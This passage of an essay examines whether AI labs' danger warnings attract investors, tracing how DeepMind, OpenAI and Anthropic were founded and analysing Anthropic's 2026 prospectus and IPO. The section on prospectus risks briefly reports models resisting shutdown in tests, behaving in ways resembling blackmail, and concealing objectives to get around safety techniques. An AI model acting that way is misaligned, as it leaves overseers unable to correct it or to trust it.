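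Fear of a rival could also explain this pattern. Both military projects had a feared rival, so we can't tell from the table whether governments funded them because the weapons were powerful or because someone else might get them first. The nanotechnology program also had rivals, but they were feared less, and its funding owed more to promises than to fear.

A larger problem for the theory that danger sells is that the government paid in the two cases where danger most clearly helped, the bomb and Strategic Computing. Governments fund weapons to be safer or stronger than their enemies and don't expect a financial return. None of the six cases includes private investors who clearly paid more for a company because of a warning about its technology. In the cases that depended on private money, investors bought shares in Genentech after it had made insulin, and sold or avoided crop companies when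 customers and regulators turned hostile. Frontier labs raise most of their money from private investors, so these cases support the view that danger warnings cost a lab money more than they support criti-hype. The bomb and Strategic Computing may be better comparisons for labs that sell to armed forces.

Regulation that came early did less harm to investment. The rules on recombinant DNA were in place before there was an industry, and the government relaxed them as experience accumulated, whereas reactor owners had to rebuild plants they had already half paid for. But biologists also hadn't had an accident, which may have mattered more than the timing.

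### Forgotten cases, and what the booms left behind

The selection problem in the sociologists' case studies applies here too, because these episodes are well known for the money people made or lost. Hardly anyone remembers the uranium warning of March 1939, which drew only polite interest from the Navy. The profitable railway mania of the 1830s is much less famous than the ruinous one that followed. Part of the reputation of Einstein's letter as the cause of the bomb project also comes from the project's own publicity. Wellerstein writes that the US government slipped copies of the letter into many early copies of Smyth's report, because a famous pacifist's support helped to justify the bomb.

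Britain's railways fit Caballero's point that capital can outlast a boom, and the Victorian historian John Francis thought the real madmen were the people who opposed them. The economist Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put this view to Odlyzko and two other historians of bubbles, who were "less sanguine". One reason for doubt is that rival companies planned the lines separately, and a better-designed network could have served the country at lower cost. The sensible comparison is with the railways Britain would have built anyway, more slowly.

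Railway track and tunnels kept carrying trains for generations after the original shareholders had lost their money. An AI chip is likely to be outdated within several years, so a crash in AI would leave behind power lines, buildings and knowledge of how to train models, but little lasting compute. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, writes that the modern prospectus also grew out of the railway manias, because investors needed to hear what could go wrong.

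## Early warnings, the founding of the labs and the question of motive

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took early money from people in circles that worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Warnings about AI therefore probably influenced who funded the labs, years before they had much to sell. Whether the labs' leaders believe their own warnings is a separate question.

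### DeepMind's first investor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, was one of the first to argue at length that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity. He hosted an annual AI conference, which the venture capitalist Peter Thiel funded, according to LittleSis, a database of ties between influential people. In 2010 two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, went to America to look for money and attended the conference. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, and Thiel invested. *Book Review*, a summary of the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine* by Mallaby (2026), gives this order of events.

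Thiel liked the investment partly because so few people agreed with it. By late 2012 he had declined to put in more, saying that DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a second review of Mallaby's book, posted on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky's main contribution was thus an introduction to Thiel, but Thiel was there because he was already paying for a conference about superintelligence.

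Sam Altman went much further in a post on February 3, 2023, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced. He wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind get funded, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was needling a critic who thinks the labs will get everyone killed, so "more than anyone else" deserves little weight. His claim about DeepMind matches the other accounts, including The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. For OpenAI, the evidence is Altman's own account of his decision, and Yudkowsky certainly didn't want that outcome. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares write that they told Altman and Elon Musk beforehand that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They seem to have convinced the two men that AI would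 be powerful, but not that they shouldn't build it.

### A lab to compete with Google

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a superintelligent machine might escape human control. Musk and Altman both read it and had met Bostrom by the end of 2015, according to a reader's comment on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

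Three months later, Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made this email public, along with many others collected in *OpenAI Email Archives*.

Popular histories put more weight on a quarrel between Musk and Google's Larry Page, which may have made Musk more determined but didn't start the project. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Page was a guest. Rivlin (2025) also describes a bitter argument about AI between them that summer, and Page reportedly called Musk's worries "speciesist". But Altman had already made his proposal in May, and Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and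 lost to Google.

Hassabis had hoped to keep the best AI researchers on a single team, which he thought would be safer. He invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, where they heard about the lab's plans. When they then backed OpenAI, he felt that they had double-crossed him by using what they heard to help start a competitor.

The emails also show how the founders used a public claim to compete. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, because the smaller figure would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. By OpenAI's own figures in Fortune (2024), Musk eventually gave the nonprofit under $45 million and everyone else gave it a little over $90 million, which together is well under a fifth of the $1 billion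 announced.

The announcement was aimed at researchers more than investors. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk wrote. In the opening paragraphs they drafted, he and Altman promised to benefit humanity but did not mention that AI might end it. That omission would be odd if they thought danger was good advertising, though Musk had already given many public warnings.

DeepMind's response quickly raised the price of talent. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers". The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, to $275,000. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He also thought it much better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, a view that can drive a race even when no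 competitor is close.

Fear of Hassabis came up in requests for money and in arguments over control. Court exhibits published by Tech Emails include Altman's request to Musk for $20 million a year for three years, and a later message to Musk saying that OpenAI's founders shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* attributes that message to Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist.

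Donations soon fell short of what OpenAI needed. In a memo of July 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk, Sutskever estimated that the research group Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. He thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware, but donors had given only a small fraction of that sum. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, told OpenAI to raise billions a year "immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. Concern about AI had been enough to start the lab, but to stay at the frontier it needed investors who expected a return.

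### Anthropic's worried investors

Dario Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI and feared that companies would neglect it if they competed to build AGI first. In 2017 he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled in a *New Yorker* interview that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the interview in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which defends the labs' sincerity. He also describes years of office politics between Amodei's faction and Brockman's. In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic.

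Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about AI, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He had also owned about 1% of DeepMind. Another investor in the round was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider AI a grave threat. In 2022 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder belonged to the same movement, bought about $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic.

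This is the clearest example of a danger warning attracting private capital, and the older cases of nuclear power, biotechnology and crops have no equivalent. It isn't quite criti-hype, though. These investors expected someone to build dangerous AI and wanted careful people in the lead, which gave them reason to prefer Anthropic. Their reasoning resembles Musk's fear of DeepMind, or the physicists' fear of Germany, more than a customer's excitement about a powerful product. A warning also gives worried investors little reason to fund a lab unless it can present itself as safer than the others.

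Together, the two sums are less than 1% of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May 2026. Worried investors mattered most when the company had almost nothing else to offer.

### Would someone else have paid?

Altman thinks AGI was a very unfashionable subject before the labs made it respectable. "People were afraid to talk to me," he said of 2014 in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025). If investors were equally afraid, the labs may have had trouble replacing the few who had listened to Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

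But Thiel already found DeepMind too mainstream in 2012, and by early 2014 Google and Facebook were both bidding for it. Facebook offered more, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. So one large buyer evidently didn't need a theory of superintelligence to make the higher offer. Google also had well over a hundred times as many chips as OpenAI in 2017, by Sutskever's estimate. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that same year.

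Around 2019, DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve simply by getting bigger, and it fell behind OpenAI for a while. In Mallaby's account, OpenAI then released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumor that Anthropic, which had already built a similar product, was about to release it. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Google might have waited longer to release its chatbots.

It is also unclear how much the pace of AI progress depended on chips. Sutskever argued in 2017 that the speed of available computers determined which breakthroughs were possible. If he was right, founding the labs two years later would have given them better computers from the start, which would have made up for much of the lost time. But OpenAI's success persuaded other companies to order huge numbers of AI chips, so a later start might have delayed the hardware too.

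The early warnings probably brought DeepMind's first funding forward by a year or two, though this is a guess based on how quickly the field became fashionable. Their larger effect was probably to create independent labs that competed with Google, because concern about Google's control of AI was an explicit reason for founding OpenAI. Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable. The reviewer on LessWrong isn't convinced, because Musk and Altman seem to have started the race for reasons that had little to do with China, the rival people usually blame.

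The warnings also affected how the labs treated safety. In November 2015 Altman planned for OpenAI's bylaws to require board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, pressed Google to accept an ethics and safety board. Founders who had never heard these arguments might not have sought either safeguard.

The practical safety effort was small at first. In July 2017 Amodei described OpenAI's safety team as himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join, while Sutskever put the whole staff at 55 in his memo. The team's work also had commercial uses. That summer Christiano, Amodei and researchers at DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behavior, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. Amodei was also one of the strongest advocates of bigger models, which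 Yudkowsky and Soares say they had advised him against before he joined OpenAI. Early safety work thus helped the race, and that counts against its benefits.

### The case against the labs

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI's danger also advertise its power. A technology powerful enough to end civilization should have no trouble with "some work emails on your behalf". Only an extraordinary technology could justify valuations this large, and hardly anything sounds more extraordinary than a machine that could end the world. Serazio says the sales pitch works "intentional or not", so his argument doesn't require anyone to lie, and a warning can be both true and profitable.

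Serazio points out that warnings in 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, but better models and fast-growing sales also came before much of it. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI too, and the themes he reports include empowerment and efficiency. Companies apparently like to show AI helping people run a business or get through their work. This suggests that the industry's marketers see fear as a poor way to win over the public, but it doesn't refute his point about investment, because the commercials are aimed at television viewers rather than venture capitalists.

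A different accusation is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made a similar argument in reply to the pause letter of March 2023. Kayser-Bril (2026) develops it for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He argues that while tobacco companies protected themselves by asking for more research into present harm, AI companies talk about future harm. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and the companies seem like the only people able to control the technology.

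His evidence is mostly about timing. Documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. She praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of Europe's AI Act.

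But ChatGPT appeared between the earlier documents and the later speech, and could have changed politicians' minds on its own. The AI Act Europe adopted in 2024 also contains special duties for the most powerful general models that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft. Alarm about those models was one reason for the addition, so if the labs raised that alarm to escape regulation, it partly backfired.

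Kayser-Bril has a stronger case about Musk, who signed the pause letter in the same month that, according to OpenAI's timeline, he started his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI is not a neutral source on Musk, but nobody disputes that xAI went on to train large models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign that letter, so his conduct is weak evidence about theirs.

According to Alexander, the most popular accusation is that warnings invite rules that favor the leading companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it in 2023. Suppose a license required safety tests costing $20 million a year. That would be 0.04% of the annualized revenue OpenAI reported in September 2026, but it could be a startup's entire budget. Such rules would also hurt Meta, which gave its models away and would have struggled to vouch for how strangers used them, so LeCun had his own reason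 to oppose them.

Altman's emails give this accusation some support. In June 2015 he proposed holding back a letter supporting AI regulation until the new lab was under way. In October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that a certain move would discourage rivals from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to a trial exhibit quoted by Willison (2026). The emails show that he thought about when to call for rules and how OpenAI's actions would affect others' access to capital, though not that he invented a danger. It is therefore reasonable to wonder whether his public statements served the same ends.

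The labs' response to actual legislation is harder to interpret. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Their opposition is weak evidence against the theory that labs want regulation that burdens small competitors, because the bill would have fallen mainly on the large companies. A company hoping to shut out rivals would also fight rules that burden only the leaders.

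### The case for sincerity

The labs' defenders rely heavily on dates. Alexander traces Amodei's concern to October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and didn't work in technology. Amodei and a few others met Yudkowsky to discuss the strategy of Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The record of that meeting shows that Amodei was more interested in AI risk than alarmed by it. According to MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would fill the universe with smiling faces instead of making people happy, and Amodei thought such failures implausible. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he doubted that an AI would "necessarily be dangerous" just because nobody understood how its perception worked. He also said that safe superintelligence "might deserve to be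 taken seriously or it might not". Alexander is right that Amodei was discussing the subject before he had anything to sell, but the meeting doesn't show him giving "the exact same warnings" as today. His remarks on a 2017 podcast, when he was an OpenAI employee worried about an arms race, are much closer to his current warnings.

The timing of Altman's warning is weaker evidence that he was sincere. He published his blog post about the greatest threat to humanity only three months before he proposed the lab, when he was already a prominent technology investor. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed risks such as privacy and disinformation but didn't mention that threat. He may have changed his mind or adjusted his message to the audience, but in either case he didn't make his most frightening claim at every opportunity.

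Researchers without a lab to promote are often worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. This view is common in the field, so an executive could express it without a commercial motive.

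The survey can't show what executives privately think. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer it. Alexander goes further and says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than anyone else, but he doesn't compare the two groups. One of his independent witnesses, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, worked for Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried, so a financial interest in AI clearly doesn't lead everyone to raise the alarm.

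Some people have risked their own money to give warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it, though he believed this might cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take them back, but he couldn't have counted on that. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. This is good reason to believe the two of them, but weaker reason to believe the executives who stayed, whose shares have become enormously valuable.

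Comparing companies is more useful for judging the executives. If frightening people about AI were an easy way to raise a share price, we would expect others in the industry to have copied it. Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also dismissed them, and the chipmaker's value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT came out. A company evidently doesn't need to talk about extinction to profit from AI, though such talk might help a lab that has no other business.

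### What motives can and can't settle

Yudkowsky and Soares have criticized these executives for years, but they think the executives' motives are irrelevant to whether a superintelligent machine would kill people. That depends on how the machine works, and a chief executive could exaggerate the danger for money and still happen to be right. To judge the danger, they say, people have to examine arguments about AI "rather than arguments about the people standing nearby".

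Motives do affect how much a warning should persuade someone who can't examine those arguments. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If its maker would warn in 60% of cases where the model was dangerous and 10% of cases where it wasn't, a warning should raise the investor's estimate to 60%. If warnings were profitable, the maker might issue one in 90% of dangerous cases and 80% of harmless ones, and the same warning should raise the estimate only to 22%. These numbers are invented, but in general people learn less from a lab's warnings when the lab gains more from issuing them.

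Proving that a lab's leaders were sincere wouldn't show how their warnings affect investment, because investors hear what a lab says and can't see what its leaders privately want. An honest speaker may also be more persuasive. Musk and Tallinn funded labs because they shared the founders' fears, so no one needed to manipulate them.

Investors could also make honest founders look like marketers by choosing which ones to fund. Suppose ten founders think AI will remake the world or destroy it, ten think it will be useful software, and all twenty say what they believe. If investors give most of the money to the first ten, the surviving labs will have leaders who talk about apocalypse, and outsiders may conclude that they adopted this talk to raise money. Old emails in which the leaders said the same things would show that they were sincere, but their beliefs would still have helped them attract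 capital.

At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky and Amodei disagreed about whether warnings attract money. Yudkowsky brought up Leo Szilard and Einstein's letter, and doubted that a president would still take such a letter seriously. Amodei replied that the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and got $100 million, though he quickly added that he meant this loosely. Yudkowsky thought prominent AI researchers might get that kind of money by saying the country needed AI to fight terrorists. He was less sure that anyone could explain the problem of making AI safe to politicians.

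### Experiments on risk messages

An experiment could test Serazio's idea directly. Researchers would give people the same description of an AI product, add an extinction warning for a random half, and ask everyone how capable the product seemed and what they would pay for it or for shares in the company. No published experiment appears to have done this. Serazio's study describes companies' commercials and doesn't measure how people react to a warning.

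The distraction argument has had a better test. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The public seems able to worry about both, but politicians have less time than survey respondents and might still neglect one problem for another.

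We would learn little from either kind of experiment about the handful of funds and chip companies that finance frontier labs. A shopper who reads that a chatbot might end the world probably knows little else about the chatbot, so the warning could change their opinion a great deal. A fund about to invest a billion dollars can test the model and inspect the accounts, and has probably heard the warning many times already.

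## What labs tell investors and what investors say they price

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), made public on October 26, 2026, contains the accounts that such a fund would want to inspect. It includes a draft prospectus, and investors can sue over what it gets wrong or leaves out, which is much harder to do over a blog post. On the cover, Anthropic says it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Buyers also get little control, because the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board.

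### The pitch

Anthropic had more freedom in the founders' letter to shareholders than in the parts of the prospectus that the rules prescribe. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the founders' remark that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". The founders also write that they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The quoted remark presents danger as a consequence of power, and Serazio thinks this connection makes warnings good advertising.

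Most of the pitch was more ordinary. On its web page for the offering, Anthropic quotes a passage about faster science, higher economic growth and cures for major diseases. It also posted its roadshow video, the presentation a company gives investors before a share sale. One of the video's eleven chapters covers "frontier and safety research", and most of the others cover products, compute, finances and customers such as the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb and the insurer AIG. If fear of AI were a strong reason to buy the shares, Anthropic's bankers would probably have given it more space in the pitch.

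In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down existential risk in the filing, mentioning it only briefly and in the passive voice. He attributes this to the company wanting to sound as normal as possible. He thinks the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to do the research that produces better AI. By his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

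Many people who fear AI consider using it to speed up a lab's research one of the most dangerous things a lab could do. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about this in public while boasting to investors that it was their "competitive advantage". DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reproduces his post. If the accusation is fair, it is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also weakens the criti-hype argument that labs' warnings serve to impress investors, because investors who hear directly that AI is speeding up a lab's research don't need to infer it from a warning.

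### Ninety-three pages of risks

Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, or about 28%. SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and owns Elon Musk's AI business, had 38 pages of risk factors in a filing of more than 250, or at most about 15%. The comparison is loose, because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and Anthropic's unusual structure needs a lot of explaining.

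The sentence in Anthropic's S-1 that attracted the most attention is more cautious than the headlines about it. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't use appropriate safeguards, but it doesn't give a probability. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

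Other passages concern Anthropic's own models, which write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model (one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) could therefore undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives. Anthropic adds that AI could progress too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

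The table sorts some of Anthropic's warnings by whether they also advertise the model's abilities, which is the test for criti-hype. The sorting is a matter of judgment.

| Warning in the prospectus | Does it also make the product look good? |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity | Yes, it implies great power |
| AI may progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Partly |
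| Models could give "meaningful assistance" to people making chemical or biological weapons | Partly, it implies scientific skill |
| Models have tried to resist shutdown in tests and behaved in ways resembling blackmail | No, customers want tools that obey |
| Anthropic's ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline | No |
| The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe | No |
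| Customers can leave with little or no notice | No |

Anthropic's safety policy sets extra requirements once AI dramatically speeds up progress. In an amendment of November 2, the company warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of that point, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The warning also served as a capability claim, so an investor could read it as a sign of new costs and delays or as a sign that the business plan was working.

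### Why companies list so many risks

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, requires companies to describe the main things that make their shares risky. Companies also have their own reason to be thorough, because shareholders who lose money will struggle to argue that they were misled about a danger the company had named. Adding another paragraph takes almost no effort. In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage long lists by requiring a summary whenever the risk section runs past 15 pages, but Anthropic's section is six times that length.

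The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that legal liability makes Anthropic's warnings more meaningful, because talking about extinction in interviews had few consequences. But companies mostly face this kind of liability for leaving risks out. A lawyer would include extinction in the list of risks if a few employees worried about it, whatever the chief executive thought. Its inclusion is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect a catastrophe or that they hoped the warning would sell shares.

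The details of a risk disclosure are more informative than its length. US courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, so a company has good reason to admit what its tests have found. Anthropic has a similar reason to be truthful about "imminently" reaching a threshold, because its internal estimates could later show whether the statement was honest. Length is still somewhat informative, as a 2014 study by the accounting researcher John Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risks write more about them.

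Warnings can also cost a company money in court. As Chakravorti notes, Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Shareholders who were warned of a danger may have no grounds for complaint, but accident victims could quote the same warning to show that Anthropic knew of the danger. A company that doesn't believe its own warnings therefore has some reason to issue fewer of them.

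### When a claim about AI breaks the law

People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a seriously misleading claim in its registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can recover roughly what they paid, up to the offering price, minus what the shares are worth when they sue. Anthropic's first buyers therefore have almost nothing to claim as long as the shares trade above $83. A broader rule against fraud covers statements made in private funding rounds, interviews and social media posts, but it usually requires investors to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

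In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants and had been listed on the Nasdaq. Presto had claimed its AI eliminated the need for people to take orders. The SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders, and that Presto hadn't disclosed that an early version ran on another company's technology. Presto accepted an order to stop violating the law, without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no fine, partly because it was short of money.

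Presto's claim was about a product already in use, so the SEC could check it. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2028 is much harder to challenge. A forecast that turns out wrong isn't fraud if the speaker believed it and didn't hide facts that undermined it. A 1995 law gives listed companies extra protection for forecasts that come with meaningful cautions, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore had less legal protection for forecasts in its prospectus than it has now that its shares trade.

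The law also limits what a company can say publicly before a securities offering. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing in June, it cited the rule that allows brief notice of a planned offering and made no claims about its business. Companies can still talk about their work in other settings. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet.

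Exaggerated warnings get much less legal scrutiny than exaggerated promises. Shareholders usually sue after the share price falls because the truth was worse than they had been told, whereas a company that overstated a danger made the truth sound worse than it was. If frightening statements raise valuations, securities law does little to discourage them unless they also contain a false claim about what the product can do.

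### Commitments to buy compute

Anthropic's contracts are better evidence of what it believes than its list of risks, because breaking them would be expensive. The October filing showed at least $475 billion of commitments to buy cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The November 2 amendment put the total at $895.4 billion. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), well above the $518 billion that Reuters had reported earlier in the year.

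About half of the total, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. In the twelve months from the end of September 2026, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that pace, which wouldn't cover the computing bill. At the end of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

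A company that expected AI to remain ordinary office software would be reckless to sign such contracts. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if growth disappoints. If he meant it, sales would grow far beyond their present level even in Anthropic's pessimistic forecast. The contracts don't show whether Anthropic's leaders fear the technology, because anyone who expected enormous demand might sign them.

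At least one large contract is easier to leave than the total suggests. Anthropic is to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus. The newsletter capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on developing models. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Investors' money can therefore reach the capability link of the feedback loop fairly directly, though these totals don't show whether any model arrived sooner because of it.

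### Earlier pitches

Anthropic's earlier pitch to investors relied more on the race between labs. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on documents in which the company sought up to $5 billion over two years. It expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the time. It told investors that the companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

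A forecast like that gives investors a reason to invest now, since they could miss the winner by waiting. Once it leaks, it also gives rivals a reason to hurry, as in the race models where the winner takes everything. By the end of October 2023, Amazon and Google had together pledged up to $6 billion to Anthropic. It's hard to say how much the forecast influenced them, because ChatGPT's success had already made many companies want a stake in a lab, and Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic its compute.

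OpenAI advised early investors in its commercial arm to treat their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It was warning them that they might lose everything and that the company might make money obsolete. The warning could have served both to prevent lawsuits and to impress people, and the wording doesn't show which purpose mattered more.

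By March 2026 OpenAI was explaining its prospects to investors as a flywheel in which compute, products and revenue reinforce one another. It hasn't published a prospectus, so it has no list of risk factors to compare with Anthropic's. It has indicated it may go public next year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

### The sale

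Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic first planned to sell. It had planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78 each, and it sold 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, not counting the banks' extra shares. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares this with SpaceX's previous record of $75 billion. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individuals.

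The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reported in October that investors expected Anthropic to be valued at $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, down from the $2 trillion projected in August. Between those dates, Anthropic's employees issued some of their most alarming warnings. The drop counts against the theory that such warnings raise a lab's valuation, but Anthropic's growth also slowed that quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks its models had lost ground to OpenAI's.

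The record sale doesn't show whether the warnings helped. If investors would have paid $90 a share for an otherwise identical company that had never mentioned extinction, the warnings cost Anthropic $7 a share, or nearly $7 billion, and the sale still broke the record. If investors would have paid only $76, the warnings earned it the same amount. An outsider would see the same $83 in both cases. People who buy newly listed shares always do so despite a list of risks, such as key staff leaving, so their purchases aren't evidence that the risks attracted them.

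The warnings were also familiar to most investors, so the prospectus may have changed few minds in either direction. The share price has since moved a lot, while the list of risks has stayed the same.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Other news that day or week |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 | $83 (offering price) | – |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | – |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% |
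| Week of November 23, low | $73.85 | Technology shares had been falling for weeks |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | Second daily gain of over 10% in a row |
| December 3, close | about $121 | Anthropic was about to join the Nasdaq 100 index |
| December 4, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | The price had just reached a record $124.17 |

The first-day figures match those in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The shares fell again the next morning. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, reports several possible reasons, including a worldwide fall in share prices, worries about Nvidia after its chief executive's departure, and Apple's plans for its own AI agent. On November 24 the shares dropped below $83, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) identifies no clear cause.

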